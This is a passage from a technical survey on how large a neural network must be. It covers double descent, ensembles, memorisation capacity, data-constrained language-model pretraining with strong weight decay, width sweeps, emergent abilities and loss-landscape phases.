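where the shared error is the expected product of two networks' errors on the same input. Averaging removes only the errors on which the networks differ. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) finds that in random-feature models the infinite error at the threshold comes from an interaction between the sampling of the data and the starting weights, so a large enough ensemble can eliminate the peak. In *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020), averaging ten such networks was enough to suppress the parts of the peak due to noise and initialisation.

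Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, track both kinds of error during training. For random-feature models exactly at the threshold, with noiseless answers, a single model's error keeps growing late in training, as in Li and Goldenfeld's regression model, while the shared error stays bounded. An ensemble can therefore train longer than a single model before its error starts to rise.

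Averaging runs achieves nothing in linear regression on a fixed set of features, because gradient descent from zero gives the same answer every time. *Learning Curves for Noisy Heterogeneous Feature-Subsampled Ridge Ensembles* (2023) also reports sharp peaks in ensembles whose members each use an equal share of the features, because all the members reach their thresholds together. Mixing members of different sizes lowered the peak when the ridge penalty was weak, but made little difference when it was strong.

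### The argument that double descent hardly appears in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent is an edge case with little practical relevance. They expect the regularisation in ordinary training, such as early stopping, to prevent the peak in test error. They also point out that the best-known studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally don't show one. In their view, double descent is useful for testing broad theories of deep learning but does not need a special explanation.

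They are probably right about the peak, but the scaling studies are weak evidence that ordinary regularisation prevents it in language models. Most large models train on so much text that they could never fit all of it, so they would stay far below the interpolation threshold with or without regularisation. When data are scarce, a larger model can still do worse than a smaller one without any second descent.

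### How much of its training text a language model could store

At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured on random data, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. They give the training text of one such model, Llama 3 from 2024, as 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. That is nearly 2,000 times what the model could store. (Seven terabytes is only 3.7 bits per token, which is too little for raw text but plausible for compressed text. Compressed text is also the fairer comparison, because the 3.6 bits measure information after compression.)

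The result is similar for an open Japanese model described in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), which has 8.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store 3.9 gigabytes. Its training text, at the same 3.7 bits per token, would come to about 5.6 terabytes, some 1,450 times as much. The amount of distinct text is probably smaller, because training switched partway through to an updated version of the same corpus. A second version, a mixture of experts, has 32.1 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them for each token. If every parameter stores 3.6 bits, its capacity is 14 gigabytes, and the text is still nearly 400 times larger.

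These models cannot memorise most of their training text, partly because their capacity is limited and partly because they train on each passage only once. Each passage is new when training reaches it, so its loss at that point measures performance on unseen text. Earlier training can lower that loss only through patterns the passage shares with earlier ones. Learning a detail that never recurs does not lower the loss on later passages, and later updates tend to overwrite it.

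One way to detect memorisation is to guess from a model's loss on a passage whether the passage was in its training set. Morris and colleagues fitted a law which predicts that this method does no better than chance when a model is trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. Llama 3 was trained on nearly 1,900, and the smaller LLM-jp-4 model on about 1,400. When Morris and colleagues checked the law on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the method scored 96 out of 100 after training on 19 million examples, but only 55 after 171 million. Guessing would score about 50. These figures are for average passages, and a model can still memorise a passage that appears many times in its training text.

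When a model trains on a small dataset many times, the details it has stored from each passage lower the training loss from the second pass onwards. Training therefore strengthens those details whether or not they help with new text.

### Training on 200 million tokens

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how to train the best possible model on a fixed amount of text if computing power were unlimited. They cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation spent on training quadruples. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens of web text and models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, these models are in a completely different position from the large ones:

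| Model | Training text, in tokens | Storage | Storage per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 3.6 GB | 0.002 bits |
| LLM-jp-4, 8.6 billion | 12 trillion | 3.9 GB | 0.003 bits |
| LLM-jp-4, 32.1 billion | 12 trillion | 14 GB | 0.01 bits |
| Kim and colleagues, 150 million | 200 million | 68 MB | 2.7 bits |
| Kim and colleagues, 1.4 billion | 200 million | 630 MB | 25 bits |

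A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits. By this estimate, their largest model had enough capacity to memorise its whole training set even if the text had been random tokens.

They first tried a standard recipe with a weight decay of 0.1, tuning the learning rate and the number of epochs for each model size. The model with 1.4 billion parameters still did worse on new text than the one with 600 million, so choosing the best training length did not make up for weak regularisation.

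They then tuned weight decay as well. The best values were 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. The often-quoted figure of 30 times the usual weight decay therefore applies only to the two largest models. With these settings, loss fell steadily as the models grew, close to the curve

loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the parameter count in billions. The loss is in nats per token, the average of −ln p for the token that actually comes next, so a reduction of 0.1 makes the right token about 10% more probable on average. The curve predicts that no single model trained this way will get below 3.43, however large it is. Without the extra regularisation, the best loss was about 3.75. The limit comes from fitting three constants to only four model sizes, although it moved by no more than 0.02 when they repeated the analysis with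 three random seeds.

### What changed in 2026

Several groups then asked how the damage from repetition depends on model size. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models, with up to a billion parameters, for as many as 16 epochs. The simplest version of their law is

loss = floor + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

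where N is the parameter count, U the number of distinct tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass. The first three terms come from an established law for single-pass training. They represent the unpredictability of language, the cost of a small model and the cost of limited training. The last term is a penalty for overfitting, which grows with both model size and repetition. In the full version of the law, each repeat does more damage than the one before.

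Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the coefficient P by about 70%, but made single-pass training slightly worse. Strong weight decay therefore helps only when the data are repeated enough times.

Lovelace and colleagues' law favours larger models and fewer epochs than Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended. For 500 million tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the earlier law gives 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, and the new one gives 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. The larger model did better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3. (Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better.) Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the single-pass law underlying the earlier advice, which came from another group's models and fitted the new ones poorly. After they refitted that law, the two analyses agreed.

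Lovelace and colleagues' own recommendations had a flaw too. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) followed the same approach on 100 million tokens, keeping weight decay fixed. The loss fell to a minimum of 3.35 at about 10¹⁹ operations, then rose as the compute budget grew. Lovelace and colleagues had tested only budgets below such a turning point.

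Baron and colleagues therefore measured how the best weight decay changes with the set-up:

best weight decay ∝ U^(−0.870) × N^(0.398) × (number of epochs)^(0.660)

Doubling the model size raises the weight decay a model needs by about 32%, and doubling the number of epochs raises it by 58%, while doubling the amount of distinct text lowers it by 45%. Repetition can matter more than model size, as *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that even a 30-million-parameter model needed a weight decay as high as 1.6 when it was trained on the same data many times.

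Other kinds of regularisation can add to the benefit of weight decay. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also trained each model to predict the next token from copies of the text with random tokens blanked out, which makes it harder to recognise a passage from incidental details. With 100 million tokens of text and tuned weight decay, this lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317, but that of a 72-million-parameter model by only about 0.006. They estimate that the method is worth about 1.3 times as much distinct text, though each update takes more computation.

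The same experiments corrected a claim about diffusion language models, which learn to fill in blanked-out tokens instead of predicting the next one. Earlier work had found that they beat ordinary models on repeated data. At 257 million parameters and a weight decay of 0.1, Xu and colleagues found the same, with losses of 3.60 and 3.88. Strong weight decay brought the ordinary model down to 3.42 and the diffusion model to 3.48. Most of the apparent advantage had come from comparing diffusion with an under-regularised rival. (The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the remaining difference does not show that diffusion is worse.)

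Changes to the data and the architecture also help. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) recommends using smaller batches than usual and cutting the documents into new sequences for each epoch. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that looping, or running the same layers several times, adds computation without much extra overfitting. The best weight decay rose with the number of distinct layers but hardly changed with the number of loops. On 100 million tokens, looping matched the best loss from enlarging the model with tuned weight decay, with 2.2 times less computation. Overfitting depended on the number of stored parameters, as expected if memorisation causes it.

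### One large model or several smaller ones

Kim and colleagues also trained several 300-million-parameter models from different random seeds and averaged their scores for each possible next token. They extrapolated that the loss would approach 3.34 as the number of models grew without limit, compared with 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size. An ensemble of just three models, with 900 million parameters in total, had a loss below 3.43. However, ensembles of smaller models, with 150 million parameters each, levelled off above 3.43.

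The best settings for an ensemble differ from those for a single model. Training each member for more epochs with less weight decay lowered the limit for the 300-million-parameter models to 3.27. Each member overfits more, but averaging removes much of the resulting error. Letting both the size and the number of members grow gave an estimated limit of 3.17. The standard recipe would need about five times as much text to match that estimate, which relies on two extrapolations, one built on the other. Without any extrapolation, an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models performed as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

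Yang and colleagues compared ensembles with single models of the same total size, using 100 million tokens and no weight decay. An ensemble of four 85-million-parameter models had a loss 0.16 nats lower than a single 340-million-parameter model of twice the width. The lack of weight decay probably disadvantaged the larger model, though Kim and colleagues found that ensembles did better even with tuned weight decay.

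They also found that the best time to stop training came earlier in larger models, after 21 epochs at 11 million parameters and 6 epochs at 680 million. When each model stopped at its best point, the larger ones generally had lower losses. Comparing all the models after 20 epochs would have favoured the small ones, for the same reason as in the knowledge-graph experiments.

Whether an ensemble is worth its cost depends on how much text there is. Baron and colleagues extended the law with the overfitting penalty to cover the number of models. By combining ensembles with tuned weight decay, they reached a loss of 3.27 at 10¹⁹ operations and below 3.20 at 10²⁰. With tuned weight decay but only one model, the loss eventually rose again at large budgets, perhaps because the tuning rules had to extrapolate too far. Their rule of thumb is that a second model becomes worthwhile above roughly

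1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9 operations

The rule gives about 2 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations for 100 million tokens and about 10²⁹ for the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. The second figure is more than 100,000 times the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on that text once. It is only a rough indication, because the rule comes from datasets of at most 400 million tokens, but it suggests why ensembles have had little place in single-pass training.

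An ensemble also takes more compute to run, but a single small model can keep most of the benefit through distillation. Kim and colleagues used eight 300-million-parameter models to generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best 300-million-parameter model trained in the ordinary way and 3.32 for the ensemble. Even when a single model of the same size generated the text, the new model matched the 3.43 limit.

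The smallest sufficient size depends on the training method. If the required loss is 3.40, the fitted curve implies that no single model of any size could reach it from 200 million tokens with tuned weight decay alone. With distillation, 300 million parameters are enough.

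## Finding the smallest sufficient size from training runs

The only reliable way to find the smallest sufficient size is to train networks of several sizes, but it is hard to tell whether a network that did badly was too small or failed for another reason.

### Reading training curves

A training curve plots training and test error against training time. Four patterns are common:

| Pattern | Usual meaning |
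|---|---|
| Both errors stay high | The network is underfitting |
| Both errors fall and the gap between them closes | The network is learning the pattern, and more training may help |
| Training error keeps falling while test error levels off or rises | The network is fitting details that do not carry over to new data |
| Training error reaches zero early and test error falls much later | The network is grokking |

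One can also plot the two errors against the amount of training data. If they have already converged at a high value, more data will hardly help, and the network probably needs to be larger or better trained. If a wide gap remains, more data should narrow it.

A run's learning curve ends when training stops, so a network that would have grokked with more training can look badly overfitted.

### What a high training error can mean

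A high training error has several possible causes, and each has its own check:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training | Train several times longer | Training error keeps falling |
| Poor optimisation | Retune the learning rate, and try other optimisers and seeds | Another run of the same size does much better |
| Too much regularisation | Reduce the weight decay, and measure training error with dropout off | Training error drops |
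| Noisy labels | Relabel a sample of the data carefully | The network's "mistakes" are mostly wrong labels |
| Too little capacity | Widen the network | Error falls on carefully labelled data, when the other checks made no difference |

To rule out too little training, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues required every run to end with a training-loss gradient close to zero, a loss that had stopped changing, and a Hessian with no negative eigenvalues. A negative eigenvalue would mean that the loss still curved downwards in some direction, so the network was at a saddle point, not a minimum. These conditions can't rule out poor optimisation, because a run can settle in a bad minimum when a better one exists.

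Comparing sizes sometimes exposes poor optimisation. A wider network can compute the same function as a narrower one if its extra weights are zero. If the wider network ends with a higher training error under the same loss, the optimiser must have missed a better solution.

Label noise is easy to mistake for a lack of capacity, because in both cases a wider network can reduce the training error. Suppose that 20% of the training labels are wrong at random. A network that has learned the pattern and memorised nothing will have a training error of about 20%, even though it is no longer underfitting. Widening it would reduce that error by letting it memorise the wrong labels, but would not make it better at the task. This is why the last check in the table uses carefully labelled data.

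### A sweep over widths

The following procedure locates both the smallest sufficient size and the interpolation threshold:

1. Choose a target level of test performance, and set aside validation and test examples with reliable labels.
2. Train networks whose widths increase by a factor of about 1.5, from one that clearly fails to one that fits every training label. Retune the learning rate at each width, and use at least ten seeds.
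3. Repeat the sweep with the training labels shuffled among the examples.
4. For each run, record the final training accuracy, the final test error, and the test error at the point where validation error was lowest.
5. Add more widths wherever the results change quickly.

The smallest sufficient size is the smallest width at which nearly all seeds reach the target on the test set. The interpolation threshold is the smallest width at which nearly all seeds fit every original training label, including the wrong ones. Training on shuffled labels shows how large a network must be to memorise the data when there is no pattern to learn. If networks fit the original labels at a much smaller width, they are relying on a pattern.

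Three seeds are too few to show that a width is reliable. If a width succeeds 80% of the time, the chance that three runs all succeed is about half, and the chance that ten all succeed is only 11%. It takes 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is at least 90%.

The comparison of true and random labels comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, which adapted the idea from randomisation tests in statistics and also used mixtures of true and random labels. When Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues measured capacity on both kinds of label, they tried three more seeds before concluding that a network could not fit a sample. The more a network's capacity rose with true labels, the smaller the gap between its training and test performance, with correlations of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for fully connected ones.

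Their results also show what to hold constant in such a comparison. Both sweeps need the same optimiser, because the advantage of stochastic gradient descent over full-batch training disappeared with random labels. Both also need the same number of classes, because merging the classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, larger ones made true labels easier to fit and random labels harder. Each random label carries fewer bits when there are fewer classes, so counting bits alone would predict that random labels become easier to fit. Shuffling the existing labels keeps the classes and their frequencies unchanged.

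### Very small networks on pairs of digits

Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, ran a sweep of this kind on a small scale, without the random labels. The networks had one hidden layer of 2 to 64 units and learned to tell two MNIST digits apart. Kumar trained each for 100 epochs with three seeds, and counted a size as sufficient if its F1 score was above 0.90 and training was stable across seeds. (The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found, and a perfect classifier scores 1.)

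| Digits | Hidden units needed | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 4 | 3,145 |
| 1 and 7, 5 and 6 | about 10 | 7,861 |
| Hard pairs such as 4 and 9 | 12 to 24 | 9,433 to 18,865 |

On the medium pairs, networks with fewer than 8 units sometimes scored well, but their results varied widely between seeds and their learning curves were erratic. Kumar treats this instability as a sign of too little capacity. Larger networks did not always do better, since 12 units beat 16 on the pair 4 and 9.

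These thresholds probably reflect the training procedure more than what the networks can represent. Logistic regression has no hidden units, yet it separates 4 from 9 well enough to pass the 0.90 mark. A single hidden ReLU unit can reproduce the logistic regression classifier exactly if its bias is large enough to keep it active for every image. Good solutions therefore existed at every size Kumar tried, but training did not reliably find them in the smallest networks. Kumar used one learning rate throughout, 0.03, the highest of the six tested. A high rate can make small networks unstable, so better tuning might well lower the thresholds.

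The required size also depends on the test data. When Kumar blanked out a random 7 × 7 patch of each image of a 4 or a 9, the F1 score was 0.847 with 24 units, 0.860 with 48 and 0.862 with 64. With a target F1 of 0.85, 24 units would no longer be enough for these damaged images.

### What disagreement between seeds shows

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied variation between seeds on a much larger scale. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each network size. The smallest networks all failed. With at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer when they varied the width, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the share that succeeded grew gradually with size.

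Zhao and colleagues take the size where the split first appears as the minimum capacity for the task. Most seeds succeeded only in noticeably larger networks. An experimenter with one run per size could therefore place the threshold almost anywhere between the size where success first becomes possible and the size where it becomes reliable. The definition of the smallest sufficient size should state the required success rate.

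More capacity can also increase disagreement between seeds. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both a rule based on sentence structure and one based on word order. Nearly all the three-layer networks scored around 70% on test sentences that distinguished the rules. With six layers, most seeds scored 100%, but a few consistently applied the wrong rule and scored 0%. Disagreement between seeds therefore suggests that a network is near a transition, but not that it is too small. Consistently poor results are better evidence that it is too small, provided the other checks have ruled out poor training.

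### Training a large network in a few directions

A different approach keeps the network large and limits how many independent numbers training can adjust. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*, wrote the D weights of a network as

w = w₀ + Aθ

where w₀ is a random starting point, A is a fixed random matrix and θ is a list of d numbers. Training changes only θ, so the weights can move in d random directions out of D. The "threshold training dimension" is the smallest d at which a run reaches a chosen loss with probability at least 1 − δ. Larsen and colleagues set δ to 0.1 for their smallest network, which they trained ten times at each dimension.

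As d increased, the success rate jumped from near 0 to near 1 over a narrow range. This happened with three convolutional networks of about 20,000 to 270,000 parameters, on several image datasets. The threshold value of d was a small fraction of the parameter count. Requiring higher accuracy raised it, and training all the weights for a few steps first lowered it. Li and colleagues had observed the threshold in 2018 and named it the intrinsic dimension, but had no theory to explain it.

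The explanation is geometric. In three-dimensional space, a random line almost always misses another line but hits a plane. More generally, a random flat surface of dimension d usually meets another of dimension m only if d + m is at least D. Larsen and colleagues extend this rule to the set of weights with a low enough loss, measuring its effective dimension by how large it looks from the starting point:

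threshold training dimension = D − effective dimension of the low-loss set

Suppose the loss is a bowl-shaped function of 1,000 weights. In 900 directions, the low-loss region extends ten times the distance from the starting point to the minimum. In the other 100, where the loss is steep, it extends a tenth of that distance. The approximation then gives an effective dimension of at least 892 and a threshold of at most about 108, so training needs roughly one adjustable number for each steep direction.

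The threshold is best read as a measure of how tightly the task constrains this particular network, given its starting point. A threshold of 500 would not mean that a network with 500 parameters could do the task. The network trained in 500 directions still uses all its weights to make predictions, whereas a plain network with 500 parameters could not connect one hidden unit to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The threshold also does not set a minimum for smaller networks, because random directions are an inefficient way to search. When Larsen and colleagues chose the directions from an earlier full training run, 20 to 60 were enough for full accuracy.

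### Raising the weight penalty until accuracy collapses

Penalising the weights of a large network can also make it underfit. Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, added β times the sum of squared weights to the error and raised β in small steps, starting each time from the previously trained weights. Eventually the weights collapsed to nearly zero and the output no longer depended on the input. In regression tasks, the collapse was smooth in networks with one hidden layer and abrupt in networks with two, as Ziyin and Ueda had predicted from simple linear networks.

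Two tiny linear networks, each with one unit per layer and trained to output 1 for an input of 1, show why. With one hidden layer, the output is the product of two weights, ab, and training minimises (1 − ab)² + β(a² + b²). The best output is 1 − β, which falls smoothly to zero at β = 1. With two hidden layers, the output is abc. The best output falls to 0.5 as β rises to about 0.40, then drops abruptly to zero. If β rises gradually during training, the network keeps the non-zero solution until β is about 0.47, when the output is 0.25. But if the weights start close enough to zero, the output goes to zero for any positive β, so the measured threshold depends on the starting weights.

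On more complex tasks, the collapse happens in stages. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, applied the method to MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 128 units and found five pronounced transitions. At each one, the network lost the ability to recognise one or more digits. Three networks with different starting weights followed almost identical curves, and a learning rate ten times higher gave the same transitions.

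This is good evidence that the order in which the digits disappear is a stable property of the task and architecture. A smaller network might fail on the same digits first, but the experiment does not test this. The penalty restricts the size of the weights, not their number, so a critical value of β can't be converted into a number of hidden units. The experiment does show that a network with plenty of parameters can underfit badly, which is why the earlier checks include reducing the weight decay.

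### How the choice of metric can create a threshold

In a width sweep, performance can seem to become adequate suddenly only because of how the experimenter scores the answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the simplest case, in which a score rises smoothly with the logarithm of model size but a benchmark reports only whether it exceeds a cutoff. The reported result therefore jumps from 0 to 1.

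This problem is at the centre of a dispute about language models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most such jumps come from the metric. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. For five tokens:

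| Probability of each token being right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 3.75 |
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test set exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, a model that is right 0.1% of the time will usually score exactly zero.

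Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of measuring accuracy, sharp jumps became smooth improvements, and with more test questions even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit.

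Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed a finer measurement for small models in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), this measurement lets researchers use small models to predict the chance of solving an individual task.

### Jumps that a smoother metric does not remove

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on certain tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model's pre-training loss fell below a threshold, even when measured with continuous metrics. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed equally well, which suggests that performance on these tasks depends on reaching a certain loss rather than a certain parameter count.

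Averaging over questions can also create a jump in measured performance. Wu and Lo, in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, dipped and then rose steadily. At first the two trends cancelled out, so the average stayed flat before rising sharply.

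Zhao and colleagues found that the split between successful and failed runs remained when they measured a continuous loss instead of accuracy. They saw the same split in a pretrained language model with half a billion parameters, after resetting part of it with 80 different seeds and retraining it on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. A model three times larger succeeded consistently on the same data. They think the jumps in individual runs are real, but that the probability of success changes smoothly with size.

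In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, some models below 160 million parameters never succeeded, while all ten seeds did at both 160 million and 410 million. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two training checkpoints. The timing varied by seed, but larger models succeeded earlier on average.

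They traced the jump to attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. Copying the patterns from just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it recovered most of the improvement. A small model that fails at the end of training may therefore have had enough capacity for the ability but too little training to learn the pattern, so the check for undertraining matters here too.

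Internal measurements may give some warning that a capability is about to appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked five Pythia training runs and found that a simpler pattern, attention to the previous token, strengthened before the models could copy repeated sequences. But with only one run per configuration, we can't tell from these data whether such a signal predicts when a particular seed will succeed.

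The dispute has narrowed since 2023 but is not settled. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, because sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are. For a width sweep, it is safest to plot a continuous loss for every seed alongside the pass rate, since a sharp rise in the pass rate alone could come from the metric, the averaging or the network itself.

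## Reading the training regime from the loss landscape

A width sweep shows which networks do badly, but finding out why usually requires retraining them with other settings. Some researchers look for the reason in the loss landscape, which is the training error as a function of the network's weights. They measure how steeply the error rises around the trained weights, and whether a path of low error connects networks trained from different starting points.

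### Load and temperature

Much of this work follows *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2021), which reduced the many settings of a training run to two variables borrowed from physics, load and temperature. Load is the amount of data relative to the size of the network, so it rises with more examples or a narrower network. The paper also counts wrong labels as extra load, which makes sense because fitting them takes up capacity. Temperature is the amount of noise in training. Smaller batches raise it because each update depends more on which examples are in the batch, and a higher learning rate amplifies that noise.

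The main experiment trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 over a grid of widths and batch sizes, with five runs at each point. It used a constant learning rate and no image augmentation, to isolate the effect of each variable.

### The four measurements

The first measurement is training loss, and the second is sharpness, the curvature of the training loss around the trained weights. Yang and colleagues report two measures of sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and its trace (the sum of all the eigenvalues).

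A network with 10 million weights has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries, so nobody computes it in full. Multiplying the Hessian H by a vector v takes only about as much work as computing one gradient, and this is enough to estimate the trace:

trace ≈ the average of vᵀHv, where each entry of v is +1 or −1 at random

The off-diagonal entries of H appear with random signs and cancel on average, leaving the sum of the diagonal. To find the largest eigenvalue, one repeatedly multiplies a random vector by H and rescales it until it points in the direction of greatest curvature.

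Yang and colleagues use centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure the similarity of two networks trained with the same settings from different random starts. CKA measures how alike each network's outputs are for every pair of inputs, then calculates how closely the two sets of measurements agree. A score of 1 means that they match. Networks that fit the training set perfectly would agree on it trivially, so Yang and colleagues use blends of two training images as inputs.

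Mode connectivity also needs two networks. Let their weights be θ₁ and θ₂. An optimiser looks for a curve of low training error between them by adjusting a third set of weights, φ, that bends the curve:

γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)φ + t²θ₂, with t running from 0 to 1

At the point t* where the error on the curve differs most from the average of the two ends,

connectivity = (error at θ₁ + error at θ₂)/2 − error at γ(t*)

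Negative connectivity means a barrier separates the two networks. If both get 2% of the training images wrong and the error rises to 30% along the curve between them, connectivity is −28. A value near zero means the networks are well connected. A positive value means the curve passes through better weights than those of either network, so training stopped short of a good minimum. If both networks have an error of 20% and the error falls to 5% along the curve, connectivity is +15.

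A negative value only means that this search found no low-loss path, and a search with a more flexible curve might find one. Yang and colleagues got similar results when they changed the search's learning rate or added a bend to the curve.

### Two transitions

The measurements divided the grid into four phases:

| Phase | Where it occurred | Training loss | Sharpness | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
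| I | Narrow networks, high temperature | high | high | negative |
| II | Wide networks, high temperature | high | high | positive |
| III | Narrow networks, low temperature | low | low | negative |
| IV | Wide networks, low temperature | low | low | near zero |

Training loss fell more than tenfold between the first two phases and the last two, and sharpness fell with it. Test accuracy improved substantially only across the other boundary, where connectivity approached zero. A network can therefore fit its training data without generalising well. A network in phase III has passed the interpolation threshold but is still too small to match the accuracy of wide networks.

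This evidence is correlational, because widening a network changes much more than its connectivity. Within phase IV, test accuracy was highest where independently trained networks were most similar, and the change across the phase was gradual.

When Yang and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong, a band of low test accuracy appeared along the boundary where training loss drops. Either widening the network or lowering the training temperature could move it across the band, so double descent occurred with both changes. This fits the view of Nakkiran and colleagues that the threshold depends on the whole training procedure.

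Narrow networks trained on these noisy labels had their best test accuracy at high temperatures, where they never fitted the training set. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results at low temperatures to too little exploration of the landscape. Memorising the wrong labels is a simpler explanation, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Yang and colleagues recommend training at a low temperature and checking connectivity. If connectivity is near zero, fitting the training set completely is safe. If it is strongly negative, they suggest a wider network, or more exploration before the loss reaches zero. Lowering the learning rate during training, which allows this early exploration, helped most at widths close to the connectivity boundary.

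More data had a different effect from more width. With more training images, test accuracy improved, but sharpness increased and connectivity got worse. Only similarity improved along with accuracy. More data thus seems to make separately trained networks agree, but keeping them connected requires a larger network.

### Why sharpness mostly follows training loss

Sharpness fell with training loss partly because of the loss function. With cross-entropy and two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability given to the right class. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Once a network fits every example confidently, most of the curvature disappears, whether it has learned the pattern or memorised the labels. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) finds that sharpness under cross-entropy goes to zero once every training point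 is correctly classified, whereas under squared error it rises and then levels off.

Sharpness is little help in detecting underfitting in classifiers when the training loss is already known, and it can mislead about generalisation. Yang and colleagues found that training on more wrong labels barely changed the sharpness of networks with a low training loss, although it worsened their connectivity. Reducing weight decay made wide networks look extremely flat, even though weight decay usually helps generalisation.

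The same function can also have very different sharpness depending on the weights that produce it. Suppose a network with two weights, a and b, outputs ab times its input and is trained to output 1 for an input of 1. When it fits exactly, the Hessian of the loss (1 − ab)² has trace 2(a² + b²). The trace is 4 when both weights are 1, and about 200 when a is 10 and b is 0.1.

A high learning rate also prevents training from settling in a very sharp region. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent at learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the steps overshoot by more and more if λ is above 2/η. Accordingly, *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that sharpness closely follows the learning-rate schedule. In *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), the learning rate grows with the network's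 width, and raw sharpness is then a poor guide because the larger steps offset the lower curvature.

Training time also complicates comparisons between model sizes. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) finds that language models move from sharp to flat regions early in training. At the same early step, the sharper of two models may simply be further behind in this process.

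### Telling a small network from a badly trained one

To see whether the landscape can distinguish a network with too few parameters from one with poor optimiser settings, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MD tree*, used 1,690 configurations of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The grid combined 13 widths, 13 batch sizes and 10 amounts of data, with five seeds for each combination. This let them calculate how much each possible fault cost:

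room for improvement = current validation error − lowest validation error reachable by changing one setting

If a larger width offers more room for improvement than a different batch size, the main fault is the network's size.

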